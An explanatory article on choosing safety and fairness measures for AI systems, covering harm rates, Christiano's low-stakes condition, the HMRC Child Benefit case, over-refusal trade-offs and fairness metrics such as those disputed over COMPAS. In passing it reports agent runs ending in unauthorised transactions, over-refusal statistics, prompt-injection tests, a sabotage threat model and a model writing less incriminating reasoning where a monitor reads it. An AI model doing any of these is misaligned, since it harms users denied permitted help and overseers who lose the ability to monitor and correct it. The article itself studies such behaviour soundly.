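# Choosing measures of safety and fairness for AI systems whose harms are spread across groups

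## Judging a system by how often it does harm

Governments, companies and police forces use AI systems that make many small decisions about people, such as which benefit claims to investigate for fraud, which faces might match a photograph, and whether to answer a chatbot user's request. These systems routinely make mistakes. Most do limited damage, but they may fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Evaluators can therefore use two kinds of measures. A safety rate measures how often a system does harm, and a fairness measure compares how it treats different groups, such as women and men. The two often agree, but an agency can also improve one at the expense of the other. Choosing among the measures means deciding what counts as harm, which groups to compare, and how much harm or unequal treatment is too much.

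### One failure or many

For some systems, the rate of harm is the wrong measure. Aviation regulators want the probability of a catastrophic failure to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet would have to fly for a billion hours before anyone would expect one such failure, so engineers cannot establish safety by counting crashes and have to argue from the design. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, takes aviation as a model for research on AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Navaie writes that most AI researchers would call a success rate of 99.9% excellent, but the other 0.1% could include an irreversible disaster. Navaie offers the one-in-a-billion figure only as an analogy, since AI has no comparable accident statistics. Scale makes the problem worse because, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out,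 even a very small failure rate produces many failures over millions of uses.

A needless fraud investigation is bad for the person investigated, but nobody would close a welfare office over a single one. The concern is how many there are, and the natural measure is the harm rate, which is the number of harmful outcomes divided by the number of occasions on which they could have occurred.

Harms of the aviation sort can be called decisive and harms of the welfare-office sort accumulating, terms adapted from *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). The paper contrasts a "decisive" route to the end of civilisation, through one abrupt event, with an "accumulative" route, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions until some shock brings them down. The distinction is just as useful for harms that never end in collapse. The paper also gives an example of the arithmetic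 usually used with a rate of harm. If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. This calculation is sensible as long as losses add up, so that many small ones are as bad as a few large ones with the same total.

One system can need both treatments. A chatbot's needless refusals accumulate, whereas working instructions for a pathogen might matter the first time.

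### Christiano's low-stakes condition

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained when an average is enough in an April 2021 essay. He called a situation "low-stakes" if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, because they can correct its behaviour before anything irreversible happens. His argument that an average is enough in such situations rests on four premises.

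1. No single decision can do much damage. Let ρ (rho) stand for the largest difference that one decision can make to how well things go.
2. People keep collecting data on the system's decisions and retraining it, with a delay of at most k decisions. The system cannot corrupt this process or seize anything important in the meantime.
3. The feedback used in retraining measures what people actually care about.
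4. The training method learns from that feedback reasonably well.

The product ρk is then roughly the most damage the system can do before a correction takes effect. Under the four premises, the system's total shortfall over T decisions, compared with an ideal system, grows no faster than ρk√T, up to a constant. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the bound on the shortfall per decision shrinks, to ρk/100 after 10,000 decisions and ρk/1,000 after a million.

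When each bad decision does little harm, average performance is enough to judge a system by. No rare case can do enough harm to outweigh a good average, so the average is a fair guide to the total harm. Designers also don't have to foresee every unusual case. When the world changes, the system does badly until people retrain it on the new cases, but its mistakes in the meantime do little harm.

The √T bound is proven only for convex problems, where training cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Neural networks have no such guarantee, so for them Christiano relied on judgement and the experiments he knew of. He also meant the low-stakes condition as a simplification that let him set aside sudden catastrophes and work on finding a good training objective. He still thought low-stakes settings could be dangerous, because things could deteriorate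 through thousands of small steps that no human understood.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) later built on the condition in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work for the UK AI Security Institute. They imagine an AI agent doing research in a sealed datacentre and let Z be the smallest number of bad actions that would amount to successful sabotage. A low error rate is good enough if the agent cannot take Z bad actions before the developers reset the datacentre. The argument fails when Z is very small or when errors from one session can add to errors from the next.

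Z, the number of harmful events that would amount to a disaster, is useful well outside datacentres. It would take a large number of wrongful investigations to amount to a disaster for a benefits agency, but a single one may be a disaster for a parent who needs the money this week.

### Low stakes for whom?

After a pilot in 2024, the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), began using airline records on a large scale in August 2025 to find Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad and lost their entitlement. The system matched records and used no learned model, but it flagged people much as a fraud detector does. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries. In each one, it immediately suspended payments and sent a letter asking for proof of UK residence. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), from the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, estimates that 38%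 of the cases proved ineligible. Another 59% proved eligible or were dropped after a check of employment records. The office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* estimates that over 8,000 eligible claimants lost their payments without warning.

The stakes looked low to HMRC. It had predicted a "small administrative burden" for eligible people and put the gross savings at £60 million, or about £7,500 for each eligible claimant it cut off. Some of those claimants told reporters about a sudden loss of income, demands for repayment and the stress of proving their case. People who had travelled within the European Economic Area got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

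Christiano's second premise, quick correction, also looks weak from the claimant's side. HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, which is fast for a government department. Yet about a quarter of the enquiries into eligible claimants were still open in mid-November, and 7% at the end of December. HMRC could not tell the auditors the average time people had waited to get their payments back.

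HMRC also had poor feedback, and an agency cannot correct for harms it does not record, however often it revises its process. Its performance figures mostly tracked compliance, as the National Audit Office found, and gave little evidence of what claimants went through.

Christiano's argument is about totals, so none of this refutes it. Eight thousand suspended payments are minor relative to a £13.3 billion benefit, and HMRC did fix the process. But the condition can hold in total and still fail for many of the people counted in that total.

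The errors were also more likely to affect residents of Northern Ireland, who often fly out from a local airport and come home through the Republic of Ireland, across a land border where no airline records them. In the data, they appeared to have left and never returned.

### Errors that fall on the same people

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what an average leaves out. Three companies are considering the same ten excellent candidates, and each wrongly rejects two, so the error rate is 20% whichever candidates they reject. If all three reject the same two, those two get no job offers. If each rejects a different pair, six people are rejected once each, but everyone still gets an offer.

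Real systems tend to fail on the same inputs. Toups and colleagues studied three commercial speech-recognition systems that got 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of a set of recorded spoken commands wrong. If the errors had been independent, all three systems would have failed together on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9%. Some recordings may be harder than others, which could explain the gap. The researchers chose not to adjust for difficulty, reasoning that what is hard for one listener may be easy for another.

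A system's error rate can fall without helping the people whom every system fails. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon improved its tool for judging whether a text is positive or negative, and the tool judged 303 more texts correctly in one test set. None of that gain came from texts that both rival tools had also got wrong.

The largest body of evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics, through online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation for all ten. If rejections were independent and each occurred at the average rate of 41.8%, fewer than 2 in 10,000 would be rejected from all ten. This comparison is rough because some positions reject far more people than others, but a better comparison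 in the paper, using each position's own rate, still found that more applicants were rejected from every position they applied for than chance would produce.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared hiring algorithm need not leave more people jobless overall. Even when firms share a ranking, some candidates have already been hired elsewhere, so a person rejected by one firm may still be hired by another. The algorithm may change who goes without a job but not how many people do. That seems right about totals, but it leaves open who those people are, which an average also omits. A wider choice of software would not solve this problem either. In a simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), twenty firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere,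 compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent.

Repeated errors can also do more damage than a count of them shows. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that an institution that keeps relying on similar recommendations may entrench a bias across many cases. They add that an average can hide harm to a subgroup. In the pymetrics data, for example, the vendor's models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants across all positions. The ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 below which US regulators may start to ask questions. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.62% of positions fell short of that standard for Black applicants.

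A harm rate therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how the harm is distributed. The usual starting point is disaggregated evaluation, reporting a rate for each group as well as overall. *Performing a Fairness Assessment*, a guide to the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, gives a toy example with 18 people in which 67% of those who should have been left alone are flagged in error. When the same people are split into three groups, the rates are 100%, 0% and 67%. Group rates still miss the job-seeker whom every firm turns down, because finding that person requires records that follow individuals from one firm to the next, and few evaluators have them.

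### A fraud detector and two groups

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect millions of claimants to go through such a review in the coming years.

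Suppose a welfare office uses a model of this kind to give every claim a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for claims that look more like past fraud. The office sets a threshold, say 0.6, and investigates every claim that scores above it. With a lower threshold, the office would catch more fraud but also investigate more honest people.

Every claimant belongs in one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. A true positive is a fraudulent claimant whom the model flags, and a false negative is a fraudulent claimant whom it misses. A false positive is an honest claimant who is flagged and investigated, which was the harm at issue when Amsterdam built its own welfare-fraud model. A true negative is an honest claimant whom the model doesn't flag. The office can count true and false positives by investigating the people it flagged. It also has to check some unflagged claims, preferably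 a random sample, to estimate the other two cells.

Let there be two groups of 1,000 claimants each.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 320 | 160 | 480 |
| False negatives | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| False positives | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| True negatives | 540 | 720 | 1,260 |
| Base rate | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
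| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 84% | 67% | 77% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the property the system looks for, here fraud. In group A, 320 + 80 = 400 of the 1,000 people committed fraud, so the base rate is 40%. The true positive rate is the share of those 400 whom the model flags, 320/400 = 80%. The false positive rate is the share of the 600 honest people whom the model flags, 60/600 = 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of the 380 flagged people who committed fraud, 320/380 = 84%.

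The model catches the same share of fraud in both groups and wrongly flags the same share of honest people, but one flag in three is wrong in group B, compared with about one in six in group A. This is because fraud has a lower base rate in group B. Group B has 800 honest members, and wrongly flagging 10% of them produces 80 false positives, against 60 in group A. It has only 200 fraudulent members, so the model catches 160, against 320 in group A. Fairness measures differ on whether this counts as unequal treatment.

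The Child Benefit case shows how much these rates can differ in practice. HMRC confirmed 38% of the cases it investigated as ineligible, which is in effect a positive predictive value of 38%, far below that of either group in the example. But its false positive rate was only roughly 0.1%, with 8,000 wrongful suspensions among the about 6.9 million families who receive Child Benefit, most of whom are entitled to it.

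## How safety rates are counted

HMRC's wrongful suspensions affected roughly 0.1% of the families who receive Child Benefit, but made up about a third of the enquiries it opened. Both figures are correct, but the first sounds trivial and the second alarming. Anyone who calculates a safety rate has to choose what to divide by, after deciding which events count as harms, who judges them, and whether a serious harm counts for more than a slight one.

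### What counts as a harm, and who judges it

Someone has to judge whether a chatbot's answer was harmful, whereas an investigation usually reveals whether a benefit claimant was honest. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the standard for safety depends on the setting, the law and local culture. Safety in healthcare may mean accurate diagnosis and patient privacy, while in a school it may mean material suited to the pupils' age.

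AI developers mostly use their own rules to count safe responses, and they publish the results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts a response as a "safe completion" if OpenAI's policies do not forbid it. The policies are stricter for users who seem to be under 18, so an answer about dieting that passes for an adult might fail for a teenager. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 counts a response as harmless if it did not help with the harm the user asked for.

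In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to give a dose for an injection and then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly, and it marked down many answers like this, including ones that discouraged drug use. Someone who runs a needle exchange might well have passed those answers. How they are graded matters because Fable 5.1 scored almost two percentage points below an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, and most of that gap came from questions about illegal drugs.

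Developers often use another AI model to grade answers, because there are too many for people to read. OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* describes an "autograder" that checks whether each output is unsafe, and Anthropic uses a Claude model to score political even-handedness. These graders can assess only the text they are given. OpenAI simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. On a matched set of tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for the more severe kinds of misbehaviour than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags were based on each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. Part of the drop in flags may therefore reflect less written evidence of misbehaviour rather than less misbehaviour.

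A refusal can be hard to count. When safeguards blocked a question to Claude Fable 5, an older model could answer in its place. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in Fable 5's score. Another tester, Vals AI, published one score that included them and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

### Messages, conversations and attempts

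Suppose two chatbots each handle a million messages. Chatbot P's users have long conversations, while most of chatbot Q's users ask a question or two and leave. Each harmful answer comes in a different conversation.

| | Chatbot P | Chatbot Q |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Conversations | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Harmful answers | 200 | 300 |
| Harmful answers per 10,000 messages | 2 | 3 |
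| Harmful answers per 10,000 conversations | 20 | 6 |

P is safer per message, and Q is safer per conversation. A parent wondering what could happen in an evening's chat should probably look at the rate per conversation. Vehicles raise the same problem. A car that averages 15 miles per hour and crashes once in 10,000 hours covers 150,000 miles between crashes. One that averages 60 miles per hour and crashes once in 5,000 hours covers 300,000. The slow car is safer per hour, but the fast one is safer per mile, and miles are the better unit for a passenger with a fixed journey.

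Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm show a similar reversal. The tests covered five versions of Claude without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product normally adds. On single prompts, Claude Mythos 5 did best, with 99.67% harmless responses, and Claude Sonnet 5 did worst, with 98.80%. Anthropic also ran whole conversations with a simulated user, and counted a conversation as passed only if the model behaved appropriately throughout. On these, Mythos 5 came last with 54%, and Sonnet 5 came second with 63%. The margins of error on those two figures are 14 and 10 points, so the new order could be chance. But chance cannot explain why all five models scored at least 98.80% on single prompts and at most 69% on whole conversations.

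The conversations were written to be difficult, and a long conversation also gives a model more chances to fail. If a model handles 98% of messages properly and its lapses are independent, it will get through about two-thirds of 20-message conversations without a lapse. OpenAI also runs simulated conversations about mental health, but it reports the share of *messages* that comply with its policies, so its scores and Anthropic's are on different scales.

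Attackers can also try more than once. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, tried to make Astra obey malicious instructions hidden in material it had to read, such as a web page. Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, those figures would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt.

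Dividing by the number of users or customers can show whom errors affect. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary on the launch of those models, discusses a safeguard that triggered in 0.03% of queries and affected 0.1% of organisations. If the triggers had fallen at random, about a quarter of organisations that sent 1,000 queries would have been affected. So unless most organisations send only a handful of queries, a few of them must have triggered the safeguard repeatedly. The commentary also argues that the count leaves out customers who may suspect interference when they get an odd answer about machine learning, even if the safeguard never triggered.

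### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A chatbot can answer a request it should have declined, or decline one it should have answered. These failures need separate rates:

- harmful compliance rate = P(harmful answer | harmful request)
- over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the harmful compliance rate covers only harmful requests and the over-refusal rate covers only harmless ones. If a refusal counts as a flag, the over-refusal rate is the false positive rate from the welfare example. The harmful compliance rate is then one minus the true positive rate, provided the model refuses whenever it does not comply. But real models can also answer safely without refusing, for instance by steering a user towards help.

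Now let a million requests arrive, of which 1% are harmful.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance rate | 2% | 1% |
| Over-refusal rate | 5% | 10% |
| Harmful answers, out of 10,000 harmful requests | 200 | 100 |
| Needless refusals, out of 990,000 harmless requests | 49,500 | 99,000 |

Y gives 100 fewer harmful answers than X but 49,500 more needless refusals, which is 495 more refusals for each harmful answer avoided. Let *w* be the number of needless refusals that would be as bad as one harmful answer. Y is better if *w* is above 495, and X is better if it is below. Few people would set *w* that high for an offensive joke, but most would set it much higher for working instructions for a bomb. *w* can't be calculated from the data, so anyone who chooses between X and Y is assuming some value for it and should state that value.

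The price also depends on how many requests are harmful. If π is the harmful share, the break-even weight is

*w* = (1 − π) × (difference in over-refusal) ÷ (π × difference in harmful compliance).

If 1% of requests are harmful (π = 1%), there are 0.99 × 0.05 ÷ (0.01 × 0.01) = 495 refusals for each harmful answer avoided. The number falls to 45 if 10% of requests are harmful and rises to 4,995 if 0.1% are. A service with many malicious users might therefore reasonably choose Y while a school's homework helper chose X, even if both used the same *w*.

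Developers make this kind of trade-off. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model refuses malicious computer-security requests in the company's coding tool much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones.

### How bad, how widespread and how likely

So far every harmful answer has counted the same. Suppose that 10 of X's 200 harmful answers are serious, and 20 of Y's 100 are. If a serious harm counts as much as *s* minor ones, X's total harm is 190 + 10*s* and Y's is 80 + 20*s*. The totals are equal when *s* is 11. If *s* is higher, Y does more harm than X, even though it gives half as many harmful answers and refuses twice as many harmless requests.

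*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) separates the parts of risk that a single rate combines. It starts with three criteria from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out what companies owe to the people their business affects. Scale is how severe a harm is, scope is how many people it may affect, and remediability is whether anyone can put it right. The paper adds likelihood, the probability that the harm happens.

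The paper measures likelihood by the share of bad outputs, though an evaluator should also consider how often people use the system for the task, since a rare failure in a very common task may still be a substantial risk. It measures scale with a severity score, such as low, moderate or high, or a weight between 0 and 1. For scope, it suggests fairness measures that show which groups a model serves worse. It leaves remediability out of the model's score because that depends on the organisation using the model. For example, a newspaper with careful editors can correct an error that would go straight to readers elsewhere.

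The 0.1% figure in the Child Benefit case measures only likelihood. It leaves out how badly a suspension hurt a parent living from payment to payment, the greater risk to residents of Northern Ireland, and how slowly HMRC corrected some of its errors.

The framework also brings fairness into a safety assessment through scope, which covers both how many people a system harms and whether they come disproportionately from certain groups. Even if a system harms very few people, nearly all of them might be from one minority.

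Raman and colleagues tried the framework on five language models that wrote political news. The subject was Donald Trump's false claim, in a 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets. A model could fail by repeating the claim without correction. It could also fail by leaving the claim out or denying it without evidence, because readers would then learn too little about a public event. A simple check for false statements might catch only the first failure. The researchers also noted that inaccurate reporting might disproportionately harm Haitian and other immigrant communities.

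Few tests of AI safety grade how severe harms are. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Of these, 79% relied mainly or wholly on a two-way result such as pass or fail. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Without such a reason, nobody knows whether a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 is twice as bad as a 2 or a hundred times as bad. Yu and colleagues recommend borrowing from fields that have worked on grading harm for longer, such as trauma medicine, which uses the Abbreviated Injury Scale.

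### What developers report

OpenAI's main results for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, are safe completion rates for different categories of harm. It draws the test conversations from difficult examples in real use. OpenAI also reports the share of hostile prompts that the model refuses, with 95% confidence intervals, and charts over-refusal alongside the safe handling of harmful requests. Astra does better on both charted measures than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so ranking it above them doesn't require weighting one measure against the other. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary for the same model, says that both measures improved but gives neither rate.

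OpenAI gives more detail about Astra's behaviour as an agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. In simulated workplaces, 3.4% of Astra's runs ended in some unintended harmful outcome, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 6.8% for unauthorised transactions and 0.0% for destructive actions. Reporting each type separately lets readers apply their own weights if, for example, they think a deleted database is worse than a mistaken purchase. Which model does better can also depend on the instructions the models are given. The small model GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse than Sol without a policy telling it when to ask the user for approval (19.7%) and slightly better with one (7.2%, against Sol's 8.0%).

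Anthropic publishes two rates for its chatbot models, one for harmful prompts and one for harmless prompts. Both sets of prompts cover the same 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic tests the models through the API, which other companies use to build products, and on claude.ai, its own chat site, where it adds a system prompt.

| | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
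|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 does better than Opus 5 on both measures. On the API, Opus 5 gives fewer harmful answers but refuses harmless requests slightly more often. If 1% of requests were harmful and these rates held in use, Opus 5 would avoid one harmful answer for about every five extra refusals, far fewer than the 495 for system Y. Anthropic has since upgraded Fable again, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes.

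Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports its automated safety test results only as changes from the previous model, such as a change of 0.10 percentage points in the text safety score. A change of that size would be large if 0.2% of responses had been unsafe before, but would hardly matter if 10% had been. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes much of its space to misuse of the model for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A rate is less useful for these harms because even the first occurrence might matter.

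The published rates show little about differences between groups. OpenAI has a separate set of tests for under-18s, but it judges those answers by stricter rules, so the scores cannot be compared with adults' scores to find a gap. Anthropic's rates above combine seven languages. If each language had an equal share of the prompts, Fable 5.1's 99.53% on claude.ai could mean 99.95% in six languages and 97% in the seventh, which would have sixty times as many harmful responses as each of the others. Researchers who have measured chatbots group by group have found differences.

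Anthropic tests for demographic bias with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. Without further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. A positive bias score means that a model's errors tend to match stereotypes, and a negative score means that they tend to go against them. Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, scored 0.03% on questions like this and −0.91% on questions that gave enough information to answer. The test covers age, race, gender, disability and other attributes. If the results are combined into a single score, errors that match stereotypes about one group can cancel out errors that go against stereotypes about another.

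### Why a test rate is not a rate in use

OpenAI built its main test for Astra from cases that its existing models still handled badly, because those models already had nearly perfect scores on its earlier tests. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Suppose a model fails on 20% of hard prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones, and one prompt in a thousand is hard. Its failure rate in use is 0.001 × 20% + 0.999 × 0.1%, or about 0.12%. A test made only of hard prompts would give 20%, which is useful to an engineer looking for faults but not to a customer who wants to know how often the model will fail.

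Hard prompts can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI's fixed set of hostile prompts came from attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. As OpenAI acknowledges, those earlier models predictably do worse on them. Some of Astra's lead may therefore come from how OpenAI chose the prompts, although half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. Anthropic faced a similar problem with Gray Swan's collection of attacks, many of which people had tailored to particular models in competitions. It now reports results only for models that were not targets in those competitions.

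A test may also leave out part of the product. Both companies ran most of these tests without the extra safeguards they use in production, which should block some harmful answers but may also block harmless requests. Anthropic's table gives Claude Fable 5 an over-refusal rate of 0.01% on the API. Outside testers, who used the model with its safeguards on, saw far more refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, and that Vals AI found it refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology. Judging that change would also require knowing how many more harmful answers got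 through.

Yu and colleagues found that most of the 210 benchmarks report a single figure with no margin of error. Some call this figure a probability of unsafe behaviour, when it is only the share of a particular set of prompts on which a model failed. The review recommends calling it an "observed frequency" and combining it with an estimate of how often such prompts occur in real use. When the researchers did this, systems with similar benchmark scores could differ tenfold in their implied risk. They also used failure rates, with estimates of how often harms occur and how severe they are, to calculate a yearly liability on the order of $10,000 for a medium-sized platform. This amount is very rough because the severity figures are assumptions, but the calculation makes those assumptions visible.

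A better calculation cannot account for harms that nobody tests for. Yu and colleagues classed 81% of the 210 benchmarks as tests of known risks with predetermined prompts. Only five benchmarks examined problems that researchers in other areas had documented but safety testers had largely ignored, a category that includes unequal harm to vulnerable groups. Only 34% included a statement of which risks they covered.

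Developers could use their own records to estimate rates in actual use. OpenAI's Codex simulation is a step towards this because it uses tasks that its staff really set. OpenAI describes the misbehaviour it found as very rare overall, but its headline result is a 53% fall relative to Sol. It also cautions that its staff's work differs from what the public does with the model.

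## Measures of fairness between groups and why they conflict

The imaginary welfare office from earlier catches 80% of the fraud in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the honest claimants in each. But it flags 38% of all claimants in group A and 24% in group B, and 84% of its flags are correct in A, compared with 67% in B.

Members of A could complain that the office investigates them much more often, and members of B that a third of the accusations against them are false. The office could reply that it investigates one in ten honest claimants in each group. All three have their figures right, but they are using different measures of fairness. Because 40% of A committed fraud and only 20% of B did, no model could satisfy all three measures while catching the same share of the fraud in both groups.

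### Six measures

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the office to flag the same share of each group:

P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B)

Demographic parity answers the complaint from group A, and an auditor can check it without knowing who committed fraud. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) notes that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends an equivalent test for risk profiling. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes demographic parity as well suited to hiring and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. The measure does not depend on whether the flags are correct. An office that flagged 300 fraudulent members of A and 300 honest members of B would pass. A perfect detector would fail because it would flag 40% of A and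 20% of B.

Equal true positive rates require the office to catch the same share of the fraud in each group:

P(flagged | fraud, A) = P(flagged | fraud, B)

Equal true positive rates, also called equality of opportunity, matter most when people want the system to select them. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, imagine a bank that predicts who will repay a loan. Among people who would repay, the bank correctly identifies 28 of 40 (70%) in an orange group but only 8 of 20 (40%) in a blue group. Creditworthy blue applicants can complain that the bank is more likely to overlook them. In fraud detection, however, equal true positive rates don't protect honest people from being investigated. An office could catch 80% of the fraud in both groups while investigating a tenth of the honest people in one and half of them in the other.

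Equal false positive rates protect those honest people:

P(flagged | honest, A) = P(flagged | honest, B)

If the harm is a needless investigation, the false positive rate is the harm rate for honest claimants, and this measure compares it between groups. Like other simple harm rates, the false positive rate does not reflect how severe the harm is. The two groups' rates could be equal even if the office restored suspended payments within a week in group A and after three months in group B.

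Equalized odds requires both true positive rates and false positive rates to be equal across groups. It addresses the complaint that a system works less well for some people than for others. The welfare office satisfies it exactly, yet its flags are wrong about twice as often in group B as in group A.

Equal positive predictive value, or predictive parity, deals with that:

P(fraud | flagged, A) = P(fraud | flagged, B)

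A caseworker who sees only the flag then has no reason to trust it less for one group. But a system can meet this requirement by selecting very few people from a group. In the loan example, 28 of the 36 orange applicants the bank picks would repay (78%), compared with 8 of the 12 blue applicants it picks (67%). If the bank picked only nine blue applicants, of whom seven would repay, the two percentages would be equal. The bank would then turn away 13 of the 20 creditworthy blue applicants, one more than before.

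Calibration applies the same idea to every score, not just to everyone above the threshold:

P(fraud | score s, A) = P(fraud | score s, B), for every score s

A stricter version, calibration within groups, also requires the score to be the correct probability, so that in each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 committed fraud. This measure addresses the complaint that the same score means different things for different people. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending, had this problem with women. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* found that 47.5% of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men.

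A score can be calibrated while using very little information about each person. The welfare office could ignore everything except group membership and give every member of A a score of 0.4 and every member of B 0.2, and the scores would be perfectly calibrated within groups. With a threshold of 0.3, the office would investigate everybody in A and nobody in B.

### Fairness to one person

Two other definitions concern individuals. Individual fairness, proposed by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2012, requires a system to treat similar people similarly, so that the difference in how it treats two claimants is never greater than the difference between their cases: D(treatment of x, treatment of y) ≤ d(x, y). This gives a claimant grounds to object if they are investigated and a neighbour with almost the same income, rent and family is not. Group measures can miss such a case, because an office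 could equalise its rates by flagging a few people at random. Choosing d is difficult because somebody has to decide whether, for example, a gap in employment makes two cases different, and that decision may contain the bias at issue. The definition also permits a system that treats everyone equally badly.

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires a system to make the same decision about a person as it would have made if that person had belonged to another group and everything that follows from membership had changed too: P(flagged if in A | this person's data) = P(flagged if in B | this person's data). It is meant to catch indirect effects, as in the Child Benefit case, where travel records made parents in Northern Ireland look like emigrants. Deleting their addresses from the data would not have helped. But nobody can observe how the same parent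 would have travelled while living in England, so the test depends on a causal model, and two reasonable models may disagree. A system that is equally inaccurate for everyone can also pass the test.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The conflict between the group measures became famous in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS. Its reporters obtained the scores, which range from 1 to 10, of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted any score above 4 as a flag.

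| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both races. In *Response to ProPublica*, published under equivant, the brand that now sells the tool, Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Other researchers found that the scores were well calibrated by race.

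The difference in false positive rates could still do harm. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives every flagged defendant the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between the two groups' average sentences then equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. If the maximum were twelve months and the minimum zero, defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 5.4 months if they were Black and 2.8 months if they were white.

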